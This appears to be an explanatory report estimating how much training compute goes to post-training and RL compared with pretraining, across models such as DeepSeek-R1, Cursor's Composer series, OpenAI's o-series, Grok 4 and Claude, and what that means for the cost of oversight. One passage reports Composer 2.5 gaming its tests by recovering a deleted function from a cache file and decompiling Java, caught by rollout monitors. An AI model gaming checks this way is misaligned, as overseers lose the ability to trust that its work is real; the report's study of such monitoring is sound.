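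Guessing the average rollout length has become more error-prone as tasks have become more varied. Lambert reproduces a chart from Microsoft AI that covers a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, 34 for competitive programming and 93 for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. Two runs with the same number of steps could therefore differ more than tenfold in compute, depending on the mix of tasks.

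Recipes that distil several specialists into one model make the count even harder. Lambert lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 among the models made this way, but gives no compute ratio for either. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is another example. Kimi (2026) announced it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but left the training details to a later technical report. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), K3's developers trained a separate expert for each combination of subject area and reasoning effort, then used all of them as teachers for a single model. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by outsiders, puts the number of experts at nine.

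Suppose each expert's RL run used 2% as much compute as pretraining. No single run would look large compared with InstructGPT's, but the nine together would use 18%. If a report gave a compute figure for "the RL run" of such a model, readers would need to check whether it covered one expert or all nine.

### Cursor's Composer models

The highest ratios come from companies that start with somebody else's model. According to Digital Applied, a web marketing company, Cursor increased RL twentyfold between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5, which share a pretrained model, and post-training compute then exceeded the compute used to pretrain the base model. That ratio is the first in the table above 100%, but it is only a lower bound, and without an absolute figure it doesn't show how large the RL run was. A ratio above 100% is easy to reach when the base model is small.

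More is public about Composer 2, partly because Cursor had to explain the model's origins. Cursor launched it in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. After users found references to Kimi, Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection and said that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute went into Moonshot's model and the rest into Cursor's own training, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. If all of Cursor's training counts as post-training, the ratio of post-training compute to base-model compute is about 300%.

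But Robinson's three quarters also includes pretraining. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, the team continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of text, mostly code, then on longer sequences, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning. In the second, the team trained the model with RL on coding tasks. Most of the first phase is next-token prediction on a large body of text, which is pretraining by any usual definition, whichever company pays for it. The true post-training ratio is therefore below 300%.

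In a smaller experiment, Cursor continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at three levels of compute, then put each version through the same fine-tuning and the same RL run. The versions that predicted code better after fine-tuning also earned higher rewards after a fixed number of RL steps. Compute spent on continued pretraining therefore partly served to improve RL, which helps to explain why a company would treat the two phases as one programme and add their compute together. However, the sum is of little use for estimating the cost of a safeguard that applies only to RL.

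It is also unclear how much compute the base model's quarter represents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes joint training on text and images, which added about 15 trillion tokens to the 15.5 trillion of Kimi K2. With 32 billion active parameters, the two rounds took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, of which K2's round took 3.0 × 10²⁴. Moonshot also did its own RL on K2.5. Depending on what Robinson included, "a quarter" could refer to amounts of compute that differ by a factor of two.

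It is also unclear whether he meant FLOP. If he did, Cursor used about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times 5.9 × 10²⁴. At 6 to 8 operations per active parameter for each token, Cursor would have processed roughly 70 to 90 trillion tokens, two to three times as many as Moonshot used for both rounds of pretraining. The number would be lower, perhaps much lower, if the inputs were very long, because attention would then add operations per token. The claim is easier to explain if he meant GPU-hours. If both companies used the same chips, and Cursor's ran at a third of the utilisation that Moonshot achieved in pretraining, 300% in GPU-hours would be 100% in FLOP.

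Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's own training and RL, a figure taken from Cursor's launch graphic. The base was again Kimi K2.5. If Cursor counted the base model's compute the same way both times, its own compute rose from 3 to about 5.7 times the base model's, an increase of 90%. The number of synthetic tasks rose 25-fold, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, so task counts are evidently a poor guide to compute.

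Cursor's share may soon fall again, because the compute for its next model will include pretraining. The company is training this much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. A drop from 85% to 50%, say, would not mean that Cursor had cut back on RL.

### Cognition's further training of Kimi models

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, started from models that had already been through a great deal of RL. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes further RL on Kimi K2.7, and two months later the company applied RL to Kimi K3 to make SWE-2. Cognition published methods and test scores for both models but no compute figures, so neither is in the table.

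The scores still suggest why developers keep spending on post-training. On FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, further RL raised the score from 30.1% to 42.3% for SWE-1.7 and from 44.2% to 50.0% for SWE-2. SWE-1.7 gained less on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, rising from 73.5% to 77.8%. Pan and colleagues argue that results like theirs are evidence against a "post-training ceiling". The results do show that Moonshot's training left room for further gains by a company that cares mainly about coding. Without compute figures, nobody can tell whether Cognition needed more or less compute than Moonshot for a given gain.

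Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and its best score across several attempts both rose throughout RL. Some researchers suspect that RL mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce, in which case only the average would rise. Cursor's result is from one company and covers only coding tasks, but it gives the company a reason to do more RL.

In Cognition's posts, "base" means the model the company started from. Kimi K2.7 is not a base model in the usual sense, because Moonshot had already post-trained it. Dividing Cognition's RL compute by the compute of the "base" would include Moonshot's RL in the denominator and make post-training look smaller than it was.

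### When two companies pay for one model

With two companies involved, "post-training share" can mean at least three things. In a made-up case that matches Robinson's quarter, Moonshot uses 90 units of compute on pretraining and 10 on post-training. Cursor then uses 100 on continued pretraining and 200 on RL, bringing the total to 400.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's share of all compute | 300 / 400 | 75% |
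| Post-training share of all compute | 210 / 400 | 53% |
| RL's share of Cursor's own compute | 200 / 300 | 67% |

The post-training ratio in this example is 210 / 190, or 111%, far below the 300% you get by counting all of Cursor's compute as post-training. If Cursor had spent 30 units on continued pretraining and 270 on RL, Cursor's share of all compute would still be 75%, but the ratio would be 280 / 120, or 233%.

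Whether to compare oversight with all the compute behind a model or just one company's share depends on who pays for the oversight. Suppose that a judge adds 50% to the compute Cursor uses for RL in the first version of the example. The extra 100 units raise the total compute behind the model by 25%, but Cursor's own compute by 33%. If a company does no pretraining, a 50% overhead on RL raises its whole training bill by close to 50%. Such a company has the most to save by skipping the check, even though its model may have cost very little to train compared with a frontier model.

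A company that builds on another company's pretrained model may still pay for it. Moonshot said in a statement on Composer 2 (reproduced in Willison 2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosts models and RL, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Any payment Cursor made under that arrangement would count toward a total in dollars but not one in GPU-hours. Adding up the totals for such models would also overstate the industry's total, because it would count the K2.5 pretraining behind both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 twice.

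### Who discloses, and what they leave out

The developers in the table had reasons to publish the figures they did. DeepSeek presented V3 as economical, and its abstract stresses that the model needed "only" 2.788 million GPU-hours. Counting just the official runs suited that message, although the company stated plainly that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Cursor gave its figure for Composer 2 while answering the charge that it had repackaged another company's model, and a broad definition of its own training made its contribution look larger. The gap between 0.2% and 300% could therefore exceed the real difference even if neither company misreported anything.

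Synthetic data makes post-training compute harder to estimate. Developers rarely report the compute used to make it separately, as DeepSeek did when it listed 5,000 GPU-hours for R1's fine-tuning data. Cursor makes some of its RL tasks by having one agent delete a feature from a working program, which another agent must rebuild. Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to tighten the programs that check the model's answers. Both methods involve running large models many times before or alongside the RL run, and neither company says how much compute this took. Summaries like those in *The Batch* don't fill the gap either. For example, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

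The training reports give no figure for oversight compute. As Composer 2.5 improved, it found ways to pass tests without doing the task. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools that use agents to read rollouts. These tools use compute in proportion to the number and length of the rollouts, but Cursor does not say how much of its 85% went to monitoring, or whether that figure includes monitoring at all.

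Published reports indicate that post-training compute was several percent of pretraining compute for open reasoning models in early 2025, and more than 10% for at least one by the end of that year. Ratios near or above 100% are based on brief statements about coding models that started from another company's weights. The open reports do not show whether post-training has caught up with pretraining for a developer that pretrains its own frontier model.

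## What is known and estimated about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI pretrain their own frontier models but generally keep the compute for each stage secret. Most of what they have disclosed is relative, such as a claim that one model used ten times as much RL as the last. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published measurements of their base models, which help separate what a model gained in pretraining from what it gained afterwards. Outsiders have tried to estimate FLOP from these disclosures. In the two cases below where a later disclosure allows a check, their estimates were too high.

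### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in December 2024 and its successor o3 four months later. At o3's launch, OpenAI (2025) said it had increased training compute by "an additional order of magnitude". The sentence comes from a passage about scaling RL, so the tenfold increase probably refers to RL compute rather than total training compute.

OpenAI also showed a chart in its launch livestream of scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against compute. The presenters did not say which kind of compute. Epoch AI argues that it was almost certainly RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the chart showed total compute, that model would probably have solved almost nothing, and OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing.

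Ten times as much RL raises the post-training ratio tenfold only if pretraining stays the same, which it probably did in this case. Kourabi and Patel write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove its progress for 18 months. But OpenAI never published o1's ratio. If it was 0.5%, o3's was about 5%, and doubling RL compute would have added 5% to o3's total training compute. If o1's ratio was 5%, o3's was 50%, and doubling RL compute would have added a third.

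### Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025

Epoch AI looked for the missing baseline in models whose developers had disclosed more. Its estimates for three of them were:

| Model | Basis of the estimate | RL compute (FLOP) | Ratio to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 2 trillion generated tokens | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation | 1.5 × 10²³ | under 1% |
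| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | 46,000 rollouts of about 10,000 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01% |

Epoch doubted that the Nvidia and Microsoft models were a good guide to o1 or o3, because they had first learned from reasoning written by other models. It concluded that RL for o1 and o3 had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP but less than the largest training runs, which had passed 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise wrote in a January 2025 essay that every company was still spending little on RL, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

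If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would soon run into the limit of what anyone could spend on a training run. Epoch put this moment "perhaps within a year" away. After that, RL could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year. The time to convergence is

months = gap / (1/m − 0.05),

where the gap is the number of factors of ten between RL compute and the frontier, m is the number of months RL takes to grow tenfold, and 0.05 is the frontier's own monthly growth in factors of ten. With the frontier starting at 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula gives:

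| RL compute at the start | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 10²³ FLOP | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 3 × 10²² FLOP | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |

The bottom row is included because Epoch's estimate for R1 was almost certainly too high. DeepSeek later disclosed that R1 took a total of 147,000 GPU-hours. At 16-bit precision, the chips could have performed at most 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, less than the 6 × 10²³ in Epoch's table. At 8-bit precision they could have reached Epoch's figure, but only at 57% utilisation. At the 3% to 9% utilisation estimated earlier for RL with long rollouts, R1 would have taken between 1.6 × 10²² and 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of its pretraining compute.

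An error of more than a factor of ten has a limited effect on the forecast, because at these growth rates each factor of ten moves the date of convergence by only about five months. The forecast depends much more on whether the growth continues. Epoch's growth figure comes from a single step between two models, and Epoch named several things that could break the trend. Developers might run out of suitable problems, or find that training on mathematics and code does little for tasks whose answers are harder to check. They might also have to spend so much on experiments that less is left for the final run.

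### Grok 4 and "pretraining scale"

Two months later, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reported that the company had already run RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. For Grok 3, xAI had mainly scaled up pretraining. It then used RL to make a reasoning version, and the results suggested that much more RL would be worthwhile.

The launch post includes a chart of Grok 4's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, as training proceeded. The horizontal axis is labelled "Compute", with no unit or scale, and the chart doesn't indicate whether this covers RL alone or all of training. One of the labels is "TTC", which probably stands for test-time compute, the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. If so, part of the axis may not measure training compute. The chart is evidence that accuracy kept rising with more compute of some kind, but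 it doesn't give the ratio of RL compute to other training compute.

xAI also wrote that the run used more than ten times as much compute as before, and people have understood this in different ways. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports it as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. Elon Musk, whom Buntz quotes in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (2025), spoke of training as a whole, with one tenfold step from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another to Grok 4.

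Musk's version is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. A slide at the launch showed the same amount of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4. If Grok 4 nevertheless took ten times as much compute in total, its RL must have used at least nine times as much as its pretraining, which does not fit the term "pretraining scale". The Information's reading fits better. On that reading, RL compute rose from 10% of pretraining compute for Grok 3 to 100% for Grok 4, released five months later.

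Even that 100% depends on whether "scale" refers to the number of chips, GPU-hours or FLOP. If xAI spent equal GPU-hours on RL and pretraining, but ran RL at a utilisation of 0.03 to 0.09 and pretraining at 0.30, RL used only 10% to 30% as many FLOP as pretraining. xAI also reported a sixfold gain in training compute efficiency, but didn't say whether the tenfold increase already includes it. If it does, the raw increase could be less than twofold.

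xAI had an incentive to make its RL compute sound large. Its co-founder Jimmy Ba said at Grok 4's launch that the company had used ten times as much compute for RL as any rival model, but rivals had not published figures that would allow a comparison. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* notes that xAI released the model without a model card or any account of how it was built.

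### How well the forecast held up

If xAI's claim is roughly right, the leading edge of RL reached pretraining scale sooner than Epoch expected. This does not quite fulfil Epoch's forecast, which was about RL catching up with the largest training runs anywhere. A model with a small pretraining run can use as much compute for RL as for pretraining well before that happens.

Other developers seem to have been much further behind. Kourabi and Patel estimate that, at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training had used less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining. They think Google did more post-training for Gemini 3, but still little compared with other labs. They put Alibaba's Qwen team at around 5% in January 2026, a month after DeepSeek reported more than 10% for V3.2. Some of these numbers are also outside estimates, and may be off by as much as the estimate for R1 was. They are consistent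 with Epoch's forecast, which was for the frontier rather than the average, but they are evidence against any claim that the whole industry had reached parity by 2026.

Epoch originally forecast that the two curves would meet in about May 2026. In September 2025 it pushed that date back a little, because it still considered post-training small enough that growth could continue at the current pace, though not for much more than another year.

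### GPT-5 and the shrinking denominator

The post-training share can also rise when a developer does less pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this happened at OpenAI. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came from an unusually large pretraining run. GPT-5, released in August, did better on many useful tasks and very likely used less compute in its final training run.

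According to Epoch, most language models before the autumn of 2024 took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Then developers found ways to make a large increase in post-training pay off. Tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining and cost far less, because post-training was so small. Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance. It illustrates this with round numbers:

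| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million | 1% | 1% |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | 10% | 9% |

Post-training costs $2 million in both rows, but the ratio is ten times as high in the second. A safeguard that adds 50% to the cost of post-training would add $1 million in either case, which is 0.5% of the total in the first and 4.5% in the second. The dollar cost of oversight is the same, though a developer looking only at the percentage might conclude that it had become nine times as expensive. With the safeguard included, a model of the same ability would cost $203 million with the old methods and $23 million with the new ones.

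These figures are not estimates of what OpenAI spent, and the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. According to Epoch, OpenAI did not apply its new methods to a base as large as GPT-4.5's because it lacked the time. Each experiment takes longer and costs more on a larger model, good RL tasks were scarce, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

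If Kourabi and Patel are right that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all share GPT-4o's base, OpenAI pretrained once and post-trained several times. If post-training each of the three models took 50% as much compute as pretraining the base, post-training all three would have taken 150% as much. Each model's own ratio therefore understates the share of the developer's training compute that goes to post-training, where oversight takes place.

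Epoch expected the trend to reverse because post-training, once it was no longer a small part of the budget, could not grow much without making the whole run larger, and because new data centres would let OpenAI return to bigger base models. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published a figure that would settle this, but in November 2026 it published evidence that its pretraining had changed.

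### What the loss curves measure

Developers usually keep their pretraining results private. But in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

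Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens in a test set, so lower is better. A loss of 0.90 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens was about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means it was about 47%.

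OpenAI measured 13 models on code from its codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The values then barely changed for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5. Kourabi and Patel had said much the same ten months before OpenAI released the data.

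The loss does not depend on RL, so two models with the same loss and different abilities must owe the difference to something that happened after pretraining. Kaplan compared the losses with the AECI, a single score that Anthropic computes for a model's overall ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written summary in Japanese, lists these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
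| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss with its own code, so Claude's losses cannot be compared with OpenAI's. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same scores for the four OpenAI models. Epoch AI publishes a similar index that scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, so Anthropic's ranking of the two does not seem to be peculiar to its method.

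The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Work done after pretraining evidently mattered more for OpenAI in this period than a better base model.

The losses are somewhat uncertain because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison between those two. Neither problem could easily produce a 22-point gap between models that score almost the same on the same test.

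### Why an effect is not an amount of compute

The table doesn't show how much compute post-training used, because the compute needed to gain an index point varies. A new method can bring a large gain with little compute. If OpenAI's statement about o3 refers to RL, o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and scored 6.5 points higher, while o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with at most about a tenth of o3's RL compute. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5.5% of the GPU-hours used for pretraining.

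Some of the gain may not have come from training compute. Better tasks, more reliable scoring programs and improved algorithms all raise the score without requiring more rollouts. Reasoning models also write long chains of thought before they answer, which contributes to the score but uses inference compute rather than training compute. OpenAI said it had increased this inference-time reasoning tenfold for o3 as well.

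The denominator, pretraining compute, is just as uncertain. Two base models can reach the same loss with very different amounts of compute if one has better data or a better algorithm. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training FLOP, which would help far more here than a plot against dates. Post-training ratios of 1%, 2% and 4% for the three Sonnet models could produce exactly the same losses and scores as ratios of 10%, 40% and 100%.

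The same problem affects the recent part of the curve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Anthropic's pretraining is improving too. Its curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the last has a much lower loss than its predecessors.

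If OpenAI and Anthropic achieved this by using more compute for pretraining, the post-training share may have stopped rising or even fallen in 2026, even if RL compute grew. If they found better algorithms instead, pretraining compute may have stayed flat while RL compute kept growing. Anthropic has released one figure that favours the second explanation, at least for its own models.

### Most 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP

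Along with the loss curve, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many with "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified on X that the total includes post-training and RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

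Anthropic's statement that training these models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total means that RL took less than that too. This is one of the few absolute limits on RL compute that a frontier developer has published. Anthropic did not say how the total divides between the stages, so the statement is compatible with almost any ratio of RL to pretraining compute. If RL used as much as pretraining, each took less than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If RL used 10% as much, it took less than about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

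The total compute of Anthropic's training runs limits how fast its RL compute can have grown. At a growth rate of tenfold every four months, a developer that used 10²³ FLOP for RL in early 2025 would have reached 10²⁶ in early 2026 and 10²⁸ by autumn. For most of Anthropic's models, growth must have slowed before then or begun from a much lower level. Epoch had predicted that growth would slow because RL would reach the compute frontier. But Anthropic's runs were no larger in total than the biggest runs of early 2025, so something other than a shortage of compute may have limited their size. McCandlish credits algorithmic improvements for much of the recent gain in ability.

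Anthropic's statement that most of this year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute allows for exceptions, which may be the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with a higher total for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov had earlier put the pretraining of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, and halved that guess, measured in chips, after the disclosure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said outsiders have generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models take. His comment and the error for R1 are reasons to think any outside estimate of a closed model's RL compute is more likely to be too high than too low.

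RL can be expensive even when a model's total FLOP is low. Suppose pretraining and RL each took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100 chips that rent for $2 an hour. Pretraining at a utilisation of 0.30 would cost about $93 million, while RL at a utilisation of 0.03 to 0.09 would cost $310 million to $930 million. So a Claude model could stay within the limit while Anthropic spent the hundreds of millions of dollars on RL that Amodei had foreseen in 2025. Newer chips and better scheduling would lower these costs, but the gap between the two stages would probably remain.

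McCandlish warns that regulators who rely on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some highly capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, even though it expects the change to bring in more of its own models than of most competitors'.

### Limits on pretraining could increase the share

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, which no developer would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

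Loss does not reflect the capabilities that RL adds. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss is also easy to manipulate, since a developer could change the training or the test format to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable.

The remaining drawback is that a developer barred from improving its base model can still improve the finished model, most obviously through RL, which raises the post-training share. Suppose a limit holds pretraining at 100 units of compute and the developer responds by raising RL from 50 units to 200. The post-training share rises from 33% to 67%, and a safeguard that adds 50% to RL compute now adds 33% to the total instead of 17%. The developer then has a stronger incentive to skip the safeguard, even though more of the training depends on it.

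Kaplan thinks RL may also carry a greater risk of misalignment than pretraining. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial. Anthropic also worries that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Kaplan would therefore track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

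## What scaling experiments say about the best split

Developers' disclosures show how much RL some of them used, but not whether they would have done better with more or less. To find that out, someone has to train many models with different amounts of pretraining and RL and compare the results. This would be too expensive at frontier scale, so researchers have either used very small models or kept one base model and varied only the RL. In the main study that varied both, the best share of compute for RL rose with total compute but stayed below a third.

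### How a single RL run improves with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how models improve during RL. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The longest took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, though on newer chips and for a much smaller model. Every 100 steps, the team tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the pass rate:

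R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. The other three quantities describe the run:

- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B is the steepness. With a higher B, the model makes most of its gain over a narrower range of compute.

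Two of the runs differed in their limit on answer length. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens, the fitted values were A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, they were A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and C_mid = 11,272. Suppose both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30. After 8,000 GPU-hours, (2,542 / 8,000)^1.92 is 0.11, so the run with shorter answers has achieved 1 / 1.11 = 90% of its possible gain of 0.31 and reached a pass rate of 0.58. For the run with longer answers, the same term is 1.91, so it has achieved only 1 / 2.91 = 34% of its possible gain of 0.345 and reached 0.42.

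| GPU-hours | Pass rate, 14,000-token limit | Pass rate, 32,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 8,000 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 32,000 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A developer who compared the two settings at 8,000 GPU-hours would pick the one that performs worse at 100,000. The fitted curve can predict this reversal in advance. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, excluding the very beginning, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, did much worse when fitted to the same data. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, but the run was levelling off near 0.65.

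In the same fit, returns diminish quickly. With the published values for that run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909), the first 50,000 GPU-hours delivered 93% of the run's maximum possible gain, and the next 50,000 delivered about 5%.

### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe close to GRPO and changed one part at a time. Numerical precision had the clearest effect on the ceiling, which rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer. Precision matters because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is sensitive to the mismatch. A different loss function, the formula that turns advantages into updates, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. So did larger batches, longer answers and a larger model.

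Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how to average the loss over answers of different lengths, how to scale the advantages, and whether to penalise long answers or cut them off. Training reached a similar ceiling much sooner when the model generated answers in a continuous stream than when generation and training alternated. The paper also lists the choice of training problems (the data curriculum) among those that mainly affect speed, but in one of its experiments, dropping problems that the model already solved 90% of the time raised the ceiling.

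The team combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all these runs had performance ceilings within 0.02 of each other, about the same as the variation among three identical runs. Several of the choices probably fix overlapping problems, so removing one matters little while the others remain.

The comparison with a larger model is the most useful evidence on how to split compute between pretraining and RL. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A better base model can evidently save a lot of RL compute. But the sigmoid describes one base model and one set of training problems, so it cannot show whether the compute for a long RL run would have improved the model more if used for pretraining.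 Interconnects' *How to scale RL* says that these fits, which predict the last part of a run from its early part, are far less informative than the power laws that relate loss to pretraining compute.

### A joint law from chess models

Shen and colleagues varied pretraining and RL together, using chess because small models can learn to play it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The RL experiments used four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each pretrained for different lengths of time, which gave 36 combinations of size and pretraining length.

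Pretraining affected the results of RL in two ways. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, and the relationship became tighter as RL compute grew. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combined the two effects in one formula for R, the fraction of puzzles of medium difficulty that a model solves at the first attempt:

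R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20).

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute in FLOP. The 20 comes from the team's reference point of 10²⁰ FLOP, so f(L) is the score after that much RL. The fitted function is f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L). At the reference point, a model with a loss of 0.50 would solve 24% of the puzzles, and one with a loss of 0.45 would solve 43%.

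The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises by roughly 0.017 (1.7 percentage points) when the number of pretraining tokens grows tenfold, and by about 0.01 when the number of parameters does. More pretraining data therefore lowers the loss and also increases the gain from later RL.

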